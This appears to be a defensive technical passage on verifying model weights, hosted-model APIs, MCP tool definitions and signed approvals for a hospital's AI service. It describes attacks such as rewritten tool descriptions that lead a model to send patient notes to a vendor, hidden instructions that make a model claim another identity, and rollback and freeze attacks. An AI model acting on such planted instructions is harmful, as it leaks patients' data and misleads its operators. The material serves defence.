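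Kliukovkin measured both methods on a rented Amazon server with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. Each test file was a tiny working model padded with random data to 2, 14 or 140 GB, about the size of a model with 1, 7 or 70 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. The results are medians of ten runs, or five for the 140 GB files.

| | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
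|---|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 1.4 s | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 2.3 s | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing afterwards | 3.3 s | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Streaming added less than 0.1% at both 14 and 140 GB. A separate pass added 7.0% at 14 GB and 53.4% at 140 GB. (The 2 GB downloads were so short that ordinary variation between runs was larger than the cost of hashing.)

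The separate pass became so slow because of the disk. After a 14 GB download, the operating system still had the files in its 32 GB of memory, so hashing them took only 13.3 seconds, or about 1 GB per second. The 140 GB of files did not fit in memory, so the program had to read them back from disk. That took nearly 20 minutes at about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit.

Hashing the files as they streamed in also added almost no time because the disk was slow. The download ran at less than 75 MB per second, so the processor had plenty of time to hash each piece before the next arrived. With a faster network and disk, hashing could become the bottleneck, depending on the hashing speed, which varies widely between set-ups.

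*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python library that checks a saved model's digest and the versions of the software packages it relies on before loading it. Hashing 1 GiB took a median of 3.3 seconds over three runs with the file already in memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues took 27 seconds for 15 GB, which is faster per gigabyte than Modelstamp but slower than Kliukovkin's separate pass.

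| Measurement | Approximate speed | Time for the hospital's 14 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Kliukovkin, separate pass at 14 GB | 1.05 GB/s | 13 s |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | 0.55 GB/s | 25 s |
| Dhekne | 0.32 GB/s | 43 s |

These speeds match network connections of roughly 2.6 to 8.4 gigabits per second. If the hospital's download is slower than that, hashing the files as they stream should add almost no time. If it is faster, the init container can download and hash several weight files in parallel, one on each processor core.

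Kliukovkin did not time the signature check. The check covers only the short signed statement, so it takes no longer for a larger model. But with keyless signing it may involve requests to outside services, and a slow or unreachable service could delay a pod longer than the hashing does.

Hashing the model once per load makes more sense than hashing it once per request. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, answering a single question took 14.5 seconds without measurement and 43.3 seconds with it, mostly because the system hashed the whole model. In a session of 50 questions, the same hashing took about 28 of 256 seconds.

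### Adding another replica

When demand rises, Kubernetes can start another replica (copy) of the service. Kliukovkin measured the time from starting a pod to its first prediction, with the storage and the image registry on the same machine. "Cold" means the machine did not already have the model's image, and "warm" means it did. The storage path in this test had no cache, so it downloaded the model every time.

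| Path | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | Cold | 38.6 s | 443.4 s | 4,585.5 s |
| Image volume | Warm | 11.5 s | 11.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Modelcar | Cold | 59.6 s | 363.3 s | 4,603.0 s |
| Modelcar | Warm | 15.4 s | 15.2 s | 15.8 s |
| Object storage | First download | 39.6 s | 137.8 s | 2,318.8 s |
| Object storage | Repeat download | 30.0 s | 128.4 s | 2,441.6 s |

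With a 140 GB image already on the machine, another replica took 11.7 seconds to start, compared with 40.7 minutes from object storage. The first start was slower with images, about twice as long at 140 GB. The runtime writes the data to disk twice, first as a compressed image and then unpacked, whereas KServe's init container writes the files once.

The 11.7 seconds don't include the time to read a full-size model, because the test server loaded only the tiny working model, not the 140 GB of padding. A real server would have to read all the weights, which would take about 18 minutes at that disk's speed unless they were still in memory. The difference between the two paths would still be large, but much smaller than the 208-fold ratio Kliukovkin reports. The short time also shows that nothing rehashed the cached files when the pod started. The runtime had checked the image when it downloaded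 it, and a warm start depends on that earlier check.

For the hospital's 14 GB model, the benefit of an image volume depends on how often pods restart on the same machine. The first start is about five minutes slower and each later start about two minutes faster, so it takes three later starts to recover the lost time. Kliukovkin's advice that images are better wherever a machine runs more than one replica holds at 2 and 140 GB, but not at 14 GB. The storage server kept the 14 GB files in memory, which made loading from it look faster than it might be elsewhere, so the hospital could recover the lost time sooner.

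Three replicas on one machine would use 42 GB of disk space if each downloaded its own 14 GB from object storage, but they could share one cached image. KServe's init container also needs enough memory. Kubernetes kept killing it during a 140 GB download until Kliukovkin raised its memory limit fourfold.

These results come from a single machine and do not cover downloads from a distant registry or many machines starting at once. They also leave out KServe's optional cache for models in object storage, which would narrow the gap. Kliukovkin wrote both the image-volume path and the proposal for checks in the init container, and so has an interest in both. The test scripts and raw data are public, so others can repeat the measurements.

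The timings from the two experiments are also not fully consistent. Downloading 14 GB took 190 seconds in the hashing test, but in the other test a whole pod started from object storage in 138 seconds. The hospital should use the differences within each test rather than add times from both. The conclusion about hashing is fairly reliable because it is based on comparing downloads on the same equipment.

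### Sequential, tree and lattice hashing

Checking the weights in GPU memory would detect changes made between download and use. It would also suit systems such as NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which can move files from storage to the GPU without passing them through the main processor. However, ordinary hash functions are poorly suited to GPUs, which get their speed from doing thousands of operations at once. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, and each step needs the result of the one before, so hashing 14 GB takes about 219 million consecutive steps.

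A Merkle tree removes most of the waiting. The program splits the data into blocks, hashes them all independently, then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one digest, the root, is left. For four blocks with digests d₁ to d₄:

R = H( H(d₁ ‖ d₂) ‖ H(d₃ ‖ d₄) )

A change to any block changes the root. If the program has stored the tree, it can update the root with few hashes. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the hospital's model would have about 1.7 million blocks and a tree of 21 levels. After a change to one block, the program would hash that block again and then 21 pairs. The drawback, according to Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019), is that every party who wants these quick updates has to keep the whole tree in memory.

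Lattice hashing needs no stored tree. It turns each block into a list of numbers and adds the lists together, position by position:

L = h(1 ‖ M₁) + h(2 ‖ M₂) + … + h(k ‖ Mₖ), with each position modulo 2¹⁶

The blocks are M₁ to Mₖ, and h is a hash function whose output the program reads as a list of 16-bit numbers. "Modulo 2¹⁶" means that totals wrap around to zero when they reach 65,536. Addition ignores order, so the program puts each block's number in front of its contents. Otherwise, someone could rearrange the blocks without changing the digest.

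Here is a toy version with three numbers per block, each modulo 10.

| Block | Hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 8, 5) |
| 2 | (9, 4, 1) |
| 3 | (6, 7, 2) |
| Total, modulo 10 | (8, 9, 8) |

Suppose that someone edits block 2 and its hash becomes (2, 5, 7). The program subtracts the old hash from the total and adds the new one:

(8, 9, 8) − (9, 4, 1) + (2, 5, 7) = (1, 10, 14), which is (1, 0, 4) modulo 10

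Adding up all three blocks again gives the same answer, but the update did not require the program to read blocks 1 and 3. With a million blocks, the update would be just as short. Facebook uses this method to distribute changes to configuration data and signs the resulting digest.

### Sentry: checking weights on the GPU

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) implements both methods on NVIDIA GPUs. Its Python library hashes a model's weights after they arrive in GPU memory and checks the result against a signed statement.

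PyTorch, the software that loads many models, scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of reading them. The first copies all the layers into a single block, which doubles the memory the model needs. The second hashes each layer separately, which is slower for models with many layers but shows which layers have changed, for example after fine-tuning. The third uses a lookup table to read the layers where they are. It was usually the fastest, and for the largest model it needed 54 MB of extra memory, compared with 8.6 GB for copying.

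Hashing the largest model, GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters), on the main processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. On an RTX A6000 workstation GPU, Sentry was up to 269 times faster than this baseline with SHA3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, it was 1.1 to 30 times faster on the same GPU and up to 52 times faster on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The gain is smaller for SHA-256 because many modern processors have special instructions for it, which make the baseline faster.

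Even the smaller figures overstate the GPU's contribution. The baseline hashed the model sequentially, although the test machine's processor had 64 cores. A Merkle tree would let those cores work in parallel too, so some of the gain may come from the tree. The hospital's model has over four times as many parameters as GPT2-XL but takes up only about 1.6 times as much space. Since hashing time depends on bytes, the results probably apply to it fairly well. They are less informative about a 140 GB model spread over several GPUs.

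Sentry's lattice hash ran up to 500 times faster than a version on the main processor, but its 64-byte digest looks too short compared with Facebook's 2 KB. An attacker could make small changes to many blocks and search for a combination that leaves the total unchanged. In 2002 the cryptographer David Wagner showed that this search gets much easier as the number of blocks grows. By his formula, forging a 64-byte digest for a model with a million blocks would take tens of trillions of short computations, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. This is a rough estimate, not a demonstrated attack, but the hospital would do better to use the Merkle version for its weights.

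Sentry uses lattice hashing for datasets because training programs read them in random order. In a test with 50,000 small images in batches of 32, checking the data took 13% of the loading and preparation time, compared with 41% on the CPU. For a set of short texts, it took 5%, compared with 76% on the CPU.

The hospital could not compare Sentry's result with the publisher's manifest, because Sentry computes a Merkle root over only the weights in memory, not an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the whole file. The hospital would first have to verify the files in the usual way, load them on a machine it trusts, compute Sentry's digest and sign it. That machine should run nothing else, because Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory when it signs. The hospital would have to repeat the process if it changed the precision of the weights or merged the adapter into them.

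Gan and Ghodsi also designed Sentry to work with GPUDirect, but they tested it in a compatibility mode that still passes data through the main processor's memory, so they did not measure the benefit of a fully direct route.

### Models larger than GPU memory

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes using the GPU to check the weights of models of 100 GB and more. If the main processor checks the weights before sending them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory could alter them after the check. The design is intended to prevent this. It uses Merkle trees, runs on Intel GPUs and is meant to work on other manufacturers' GPUs too.

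They say that checking a 100 GB model would take seconds instead of minutes. This is plausible if the model is already in main memory, since 100 GB would take about three seconds to reach the GPU at the 32 GB per second they give for that connection. Their other figure, a delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte, cannot include this transfer, which takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte. On a disk like the one in Kliukovkin's test, reading 100 GB would take nearly 13 minutes, so faster hashing would make no noticeable difference.

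For a model that doesn't fit in GPU memory, their method loads and hashes one piece at a time, freeing the memory after each. The server then has to load the pieces again to use them, which reopens the gap between checking and use. They also propose dividing the model among several GPUs, which avoids this if each GPU keeps its share in memory.

The PyTorch example in their paper has a similar flaw. It reads and hashes the model file, then gives PyTorch the file's name, so PyTorch reads the file from disk again. If someone swaps the file between the two reads, PyTorch loads an unchecked model. A safer loader would hash the bytes and pass those same bytes to PyTorch, or hash the weights after they are in GPU memory, as Sentry does.

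## Checking components that have no file to hash

Two parts of the hospital's service run on other companies' computers. The hosted model's vendor keeps the weights, so the hospital sees only the text the model returns. A second vendor runs the drug-interaction tool and can change the tool's behavior, or the description of it that the model reads, between calls. The hospital has no file to hash in either case, but it can still make several checks of varying strength.

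| Check | What it gives the hospital |
|---|---|
| Version name of the hosted model | A promise |
| Vendor's signed statement | A promise from an identified party |
| Remote attestation of the vendor's server | Proof of identity, if the hospital knows the right digests and trusts the hardware |
| Comparing answers with a trusted copy of the model | Statistical evidence of identity |
| Comparing answers with the same service's earlier ones | Statistical evidence of change |
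| Digest of a prompt or tool description | Proof that the text is the same, but not the behaviour |
| Signed registry entry for a tool | Proof of who listed it, and a promise about what it does |
| Test calls to a tool | Evidence about the inputs tested |
| Bill for each run | A record of what the service used, as reliable as the program that writes it |

### What the model's vendor can offer

The simplest check is the version name. The hospital should request a dated version if the vendor offers one, and log the name returned with each answer. Bruckner (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, often lists the same weights under several names, including rolling ones that end in "latest". Even a dated name is only text sent by the vendor's server, so it doesn't prove which weights produced the answer.

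Asking a model to identify itself does not help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models such questions 500 times each. The answers gave at most a family name and a developer. Direct questions about size or compression got a correct answer less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked.

A signed statement is more useful in a dispute. The vendor could state which weights it serves under a given model name, at what numerical precision and between which dates. The hospital could then hold the vendor to that statement, but the signature would not show that the server actually ran those weights as described.

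Remote attestation could show a hospital which model a vendor is running. The processor's signed report would have to cover the weights, the program and the key that encrypts the hospital's connection. Without the key, the vendor could attest one machine and answer from another. The hospital also needs a reference digest to compare with the one in the report. It can compute this for an open model if the vendor serves the published files unconverted. For a closed model, it can only check that the reported digest matches the vendor's own figure or an earlier report. Cai and colleagues see attestation hardware as the route to provable integrity, but this depends on vendors adopting it.

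Zero-knowledge proofs are as impractical here as they are for training. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts their running time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. In a faster method, the vendor and verifier use the same random seed, and the verifier reproduces the answer on a trusted copy of the model and compares the tokens. This detects 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive version in which the vendor also saves short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Both methods need a trusted copy of the model, and the fingerprints also need the vendor's cooperation.

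### Testing whether the answers come from the named model

Without the vendor's help, the hospital can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted reference. For an open model, the reference is a copy the hospital runs itself, and for a closed model bought through a reseller, it is the developer's official service.

Some sellers swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints (access points for particular models) from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. Most resellers in this market hide who runs them, so the failure rate probably doesn't apply to an established vendor.

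Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, base their test on a habit. When several tools would do a job equally well, each model has its own preferences among them. Those preferences survive many changes in wording that would alter ordinary text. The test works like this:

1. The auditor writes 20 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several equivalent tools for each.
2. It sends each task 50 times to the reference and 50 times to the service, shuffling the order of the tools. That makes 1,000 requests to each.
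3. It counts how often each one chose each tool. Answers with no tool call, or a malformed one, count as separate choices.
4. For each task, it subtracts the service's share for each choice from the reference's share, squares the differences and adds them up. It then adds the totals for the 20 tasks.
5. It mixes the two sets of answers for each task, deals them into two new groups at random and computes the total again. It does this 1,000 times.
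6. If the real total exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

Here is an invented result for one task:

| Tool chosen | Reference | Service |
|---|---|---|
| create_event | 30 | 18 |
| schedule_meeting | 15 | 24 |
| add_event | 5 | 8 |

The distance is (0.60 − 0.36)² + (0.30 − 0.48)² + (0.10 − 0.16)² = 0.094. Randomly shuffling these 100 answers gives an average distance of about 0.024, so the result on this task suggests a different model. Results on the other 19 tasks could strengthen or weaken that evidence.

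In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the test detected all 630 pairings of different models and raised no false alarms in 36 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 36 comparisons, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 8%. An audit costs less than a dollar. With 500 requests instead of 1,000, the test still detected 99.8% of the pairings.

The test has several known weaknesses:

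- **Compressed models.** It accepted both of the 8-bit versions that Wang and colleagues tried and one of the two 4-bit versions. This is a common limitation. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, check where each answer ranks among 100 answers from a local copy, and their test also missed most 8-bit substitutions.
- **Changed system prompts.** Hidden instructions caused one false alarm in 15 trials. Two tests based on text did much worse, with 10 false alarms for Model Equality Testing (MET) and 8 for Zhu and colleagues' test. But instructions that imitated an agent framework caused 2 false alarms in 6 for AgentProv.
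- **Partial substitution.** The test accepted a service that answered half its requests with GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve so many genuine answers limits the benefit of cheating, but a vendor could still save a lot by replacing half of them.

### When an honest vendor fails the test

A vendor can change how it runs a model without changing the model. It might turn off step-by-step reasoning, add a safety instruction or adjust how randomly the model picks words. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six existing tests on honest services that used settings allowed by the model's documentation or common practice. Every test wrongly rejected some of them. Three of the tests, including MET and the one by Zhu and colleagues, rejected every service that had reasoning switched off.

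AgentProv also did poorly here, wrongly flagging 20% of honest services even in the default settings. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding of no false alarms in 36 comparisons. Lu and colleagues' result calls for some caution, because they wrote their own version of the test from the published description and were promoting a rival. But they suggest a plausible cause for the false alarms: a model's answers vary from one session to another. Wang and colleagues' comparisons split a single set of answers in two, which would hide such variation. The hospital can check whether this variation causes false alarms by testing its reference against itself on two different days.

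A larger audit produces a higher rate of false alarms, because more data makes harmless differences easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default settings, the rate rose from 24% to 37% as they quadrupled the number of tasks.

The remedy is to make the permitted settings part of the claim. The auditor collects reference answers under each permitted combination of settings, and rejects the service only if no single combination explains all the evidence. Across 18 experiments, this method caught 97% of substitutes with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It was weakest on blends of the named model with its predecessor. The hospital should therefore have the vendor list its permitted settings in the contract, and should copy them into the bill. If the list allowed any system prompt and any precision, the auditor would have very little to test.

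### Finding a few substituted answers

A vendor could also send only one request in ten to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. The auditor needs the model's weights, and scores each answer with a local copy:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how surprising the answer's token at position t is to the local copy, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise when the copy chooses the token itself. An ordinary answer scores near zero. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts the copy's temperature, the setting for randomness, until the scores add up to roughly zero, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. For one model, Qwen3.8-27B, more than 5 or 7 such answers out of 200, depending on the type of request,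 counted as evidence of substitution.

Two hundred requests cost less than 16 cents, and the test also took a few minutes on a graphics processor. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. They relied on documentation and a short probe, so the rate assumes that classification was correct. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 set-ups.

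The test was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model, served by the model's own developer. On long answers, it detected the older release at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. Models compressed to a 4-bit format passed on short answers. A service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% to 99% of audits.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for estimating what share of traffic goes to a substitute model. The method works only if the auditor already has samples from that substitute.

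### When the vendor is the only source

If the hosted model's vendor is also its developer and the weights are secret, the hospital has no independent reference and can only compare the service with its past behavior. The hospital should collect a baseline on the day it approves the model, because it can't collect that baseline later.

Cheap methods can detect changes in a model served through an API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the response, so that a slight change in the model can change which one appears. It reports costs 30 times lower than those of existing methods. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that a one-token prompt can reveal as little as a single step of fine-tuning if the vendor returns token probabilities. In March 2025, Cai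 and colleagues listed seven of eleven providers as returning at least some of these probabilities.

Bruckner asks for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as a random number from 1 to 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 English trials, while GPT-4o's answers were split among 42, 37 and 57. With 240 requests, the method wrongly rejects about 9.5% of genuine models and wrongly accepts the same share of impostors. It is also sensitive to differences between hosts. In 10 of 34 cases, the same model from two providers differed more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result by saying the gap is bigger than two distinct models typically show, but acknowledges that compression or an update could be the cause.

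Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run weekly, should raise two or three a year even if the vendor has changed nothing.

### Digests of prompts and tool descriptions

The hospital can get firmer evidence about text that it sends or receives in full. It can hash the template of its standing prompt like any other file, before the service inserts a patient's note.

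The number of input tokens a vendor bills for may reveal instructions it has added to the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared the input token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the counts the official format would produce. The counts differed for 44% of the endpoints. Nine endpoints each showed a constant surplus of between 1 and 25 tokens, which suggests hidden text. The method needs the model's tokenizer, so it suits open models best.

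Tools are harder, because the hospital has to check both a description and a program. Many AI systems reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to offer tools to a model. The server sends a definition like this one for each tool:

```json
{
  "name": "check_interactions",
  "description": "Lists known interactions between drugs.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
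    "properties": {
      "drugs": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
    },
    "required": ["drugs"]
  }
}
```

The model uses the tool's definition to determine when to call the tool and what to send. Suppose someone at the vendor adds a field called "context" and writes in its description that it should contain the patient's full note. The tool's name and address stay the same, but the model may start sending notes to the vendor. Security researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull".

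MCP does little to prevent this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, says that MCP has no cryptographic integrity check for tool definitions and that clients do not alert users when a definition changes. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for stronger definitions, says that clients typically don't fetch and check the whole definition again after the first approval.

The hospital can add the check itself, in a gateway that all tool calls pass through:

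1. Staff review the definition. The gateway rewrites it with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, then stores its digest.
2. Each time the service connects, the gateway fetches the definitions again and recomputes the digests.
3. It gives the model only the definitions that match, using the copy that it has just checked.

Any rewriting of the text before hashing has to be identical every time. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) once hashed descriptions without removing stray spaces, which the original program had removed, and got 34 false reports of change among 781 entries.

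### How often tools change

Bharti followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, about 12% of the registry records had changed, but only 3.3% of the descriptions had. Three-quarters of the servers never changed. Rechecking only the most changeable 5% would have caught about a fifth of later description changes among servers already in the registry. Bharti recommends a new review whenever a digest changes, as well as regularly checking the whole list. The hospital has few enough tools to check them all at every connection.

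These figures don't show how often the tools themselves changed. A registry description is a summary of at most 100 characters, while the live server sends the definitions that the model reads. The hospital should therefore hash the definitions the server sends.

Even a matching definition does not verify the program behind it. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses although the version numbers had not changed, three of them after the same version was reinstalled.

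Chen and colleagues propose checking the tool with test calls. At approval, the hospital would record the tool's responses to a large set of valid inputs, leaving out details such as timestamps. Later, it would send a secret random selection of those inputs and compare the new responses with the recorded ones. In one experiment with 32 calls per check, the method wrongly accepted a replaced tool 0.6% of the time when the test set contained an input that exposed the difference. Two other replacements passed every time because no input in the set exposed the difference.

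For the drug-interaction tool, the test calls could include drug pairs whose interactions have been settled for decades, such as warfarin and aspirin. Newer drugs would cause false alarms whenever the vendor updated its data. Test calls can't reveal whether a tool that answers correctly is copying patients' data elsewhere.

### Tools and skills chosen during operation

Suppose the hospital turns the summariser into an agent that can search a registry and choose its own tools. It may also load skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. On Monday it might use a unit converter that nobody knew about when the build system wrote the bill on Friday. A bill written at build time can list where the agent may look, but not which tools and skills it will choose.

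An allow-list restricts the choice to approved tools. It should identify each tool by its server and the digest of its definition, because anyone can copy a name. In Chen and colleagues' tests, programs that chose tools by their descriptions did little better than chance when impostors had copied the text. A signed registry could keep such a list for many organisations. Its signature would show that the registry listed a particular definition, but the hospital would still depend on the registry's review of the tool.

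The allow-list should also limit what each tool may do. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta (2026) proposes that the bill also list tool permissions, what the agent's credentials can access and the points that require human approval. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sketches an MCP server entry containing a digest, permissions and a signature, but offers no software to produce it. Existing generators for agents mostly list components, and *AgentFlow* (2026) found that they record few of the links between an agent and its models, prompts and tools. A reader may therefore be unable to tell which agent can call which tool.

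A bill for each run records what the agent actually had. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes one for skills that separates those installed from those the agent could see, those it activated and those it excluded. Extended to the hospital's other components, it might look like this, with shortened digests:

```json
{
  "run": "5831",
  "prompt": {"name": "summary-instructions", "sha256": "b47c..."},
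  "hostedModel": {
    "requested": "vendor-long-2026-09",
    "returned": "vendor-long-2026-09",
    "basis": "vendor statement"
  },
  "tools": [
    {"name": "check_interactions", "definition": "91ea...", "calls": 2},
    {"name": "convert_units", "definition": "3c07...", "calls": 0}
  ],
  "skills": [
    {"name": "discharge-letter", "sha256": "e5d2...", "status": "excluded"}
  ]
}
```

The unit converter belongs in the record even though the agent never called it. Its description was part of the model's input, and a malicious description can influence a model even if the tool is never used. The "basis" field keeps a reader from mistaking the vendor's version name for a verified identity.

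The gateway should write this record, since an agent misled by a malicious tool might leave the tool out. The record still covers only what passes through the gateway. If the drug-interaction vendor starts forwarding queries to its own language model, the hospital's record will show the same tool with the same digest.

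## Issuing, renewing and revoking trust assertions

An honest statement that the hospital's quality team signs about a model can be wrong three months later. For example, a scan from March doesn't cover an attack technique that researchers publish in June. Checking the signature again won't reveal the problem, because neither the statement nor the key has changed. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe two failures. A signature may stop verifying on its expiry date although the signed item is still sound, or it may keep verifying after someone has found the signed information unreliable.

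The hospital therefore has to manage each trust assertion after signing it. Someone issues the assertion for a limited purpose, others rely on it, and eventually someone renews, replaces or withdraws it, or lets it expire.

### What an assertion has to contain

Suppose the quality team approves version 4 of the hospital's adapter. In an invented format, the content of its signed statement might be:

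```json
{
  "id": "approval-412",
  "subject": {
    "name": "note-style-adapter",
    "version": 4,
    "sha256": "e3f8..."
  },
  "claimType": "approved-for-use",
  "scope": "summaries of adult inpatient notes",
  "issuer": "quality-team",
  "issued": "2026-09-01T09:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "basis": ["dataset-approval-377", "training-record-390", "test-result-398"],
  "statusSource": "hospital-model-status"
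}
```

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Subject digest | Someone attaches the approval to different files with the same name |
| Claim type and scope | A verifier mistakes a scan result for an approval, or applies the approval to children's notes |
| Issuer | Nobody can check whether the signer had the authority to approve the model |
| Time of issue | A verifier can't put two conflicting statements in order |
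| Validity period | The approval lasts until somebody remembers to withdraw it |
| Basis | Staff can't find the approvals that relied on a claim they have withdrawn |
| Status source | A verifier doesn't know where to look for a withdrawal |

The verifier should accept only status sources that the hospital has configured. Otherwise, someone with a stolen key could sign an approval that points to a status list they control.

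Existing formats cover some of these fields. An OpenSSF model signature includes the digests and a claim type, but no validity period or status source. The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues requires an issuer and a subject. The subject is a name that the issuer chooses, such as "vendor.product.example", and it need not identify particular bytes. The hospital needs both the digest, which identifies the exact file, and a name shared by every version, which lets a verifier find later statements about the same product.

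Assertions such as "approved for use" and "no known vulnerabilities" should expire, because they are judgements that new information can overturn. The right period depends on how quickly the facts change and how long the hospital could tolerate a mistake. An assertion that records an event, such as "the training server trained adapter 4 on the notes with this digest", does not need an expiry date because its truth does not change over time.

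Renewing a judgement should mean repeating the work behind it, because an expiry date offers no protection if a script extends every approval by 90 days.

### Keys, certificates and claims expire separately

| What expires | What should stop | Effect on earlier signatures |
|---|---|---|
| A key | Signing with it | None |
| A certificate | Accepting new signatures under it | They stand if someone can prove when the signer made them |
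| A claim | Relying on the statement | The signature still verifies, but the verifier should reject the claim |

Keyless signing depends on the middle row. According to Sigstore, its certificates last ten minutes. If a certificate is valid from 10:00 to 10:10 and the transparency log recorded the signature at 10:04, a verifier can still accept the signature in 2030. It tests whether:

start of certificate ≤ signing time ≤ end of certificate

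The test doesn't depend on when verification happens. Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that without proof of the signing time, certificates would have to last months or years, signers would have to periodically re-sign their files, and verifiers would have to keep fetching new certificates.

The signing time has to come from a source other than the signer, because anyone who steals the key can write any date into a statement. This source can be a transparency log or a timestamp authority, which signs a digest together with the current time. Santesson and Housley (2026) describe signing services that create a new key and certificate for every signature, so the certificate's issue date shows the time of signing.

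Many model signatures have no such proof. According to Red Hat, the signature file includes a log entry and timestamp only if the publisher used Sigstore's services. With a plain key, the file includes just the public key, and with an ordinary certificate, it includes the certificate chain. The hospital can partly make up for this by recording the date and the signature's digest when it first verifies a model. That record shows the signature existed by then, which may matter if someone later steals the publisher's key.

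### How an old model passes every check

Suppose that the hospital withdrew adapter 3 because it dropped negations, so that "no chest pain" could become "chest pain" in a summary. An attacker with write access to the storage could then carry out a rollback attack by putting adapter 3 back with its genuine signature. OpenSSF advises checking a model's signature each time someone uses the model, but every check would pass here because the digests match and the signer is the right one.

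Kliukovkin proposes that the verifier also require the expected model name and, where available, version. This stops the attack if the hospital has specified version 4 somewhere the attacker can't edit. It doesn't help if the publisher has withdrawn that version. Kliukovkin lists freshness as an open question.

The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, offers an answer. The publisher keeps a signed list of current files, and clients stop trusting the list unless the publisher keeps renewing it. TUF divides the signing among four roles. The hospital could use them for its models like this:

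| Role | What it signs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use | Any two of three managers must sign |
| Targets | The names and digests of approved files | List 13 includes adapter 4 but no longer includes adapter 3 |
| Snapshot | The version number of the current targets list | "The current list is number 13" |
| Timestamp | The digest and version of the current snapshot | Expires after ten days |

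Only the timestamp key has to be on a connected server, where a program uses it to renew the timestamp. The specification recommends storing the keys for the other three roles offline.

Before downloading a model, a client does the following:

1. It looks for a newer root file, in case any keys have changed.
2. It fetches the timestamp and checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number, which must not be lower than the last one it accepted.
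3. It fetches the snapshot, compares its digest with the one in the timestamp, and checks that no version number in it has gone down.
4. It fetches the targets list and checks that its version matches the snapshot.
5. It downloads the model only if the list includes it, and compares the digests.

If an attacker replays last month's files, a client that has already accepted list 13 will reject list 12. A client that has never seen list 13 will accept list 12 until the old timestamp expires. Hiding an update this way is called a freeze attack. Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* uses a ten-day timestamp in its example, which would let an attacker hide a withdrawal for up to ten days.

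When a client runs on Kubernetes, each new pod starts with an empty disk, so it has no record of the highest version that earlier pods accepted. Unless the hospital stores that number outside the pod, only the expiry date protects a new pod. Expiry depends on the machine's clock, and *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010), the paper that introduced TUF, warns that an attacker who can change the clock may be able to keep expired files in use.

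The hospital also has to keep the list up to date, because TUF compares the versions of its own files and doesn't check which model is newer. If list 13 still included adapter 3, a client could install it.

Some organisations may think they have this protection when they don't. Petrov (2026) explains that Sigstore recommends TUF for distributing its trust root, which includes certificates, public keys and configuration files. This protects the keys that a verifier uses, but it doesn't give the verifier a list of current models, so the hospital would have to set one up separately.

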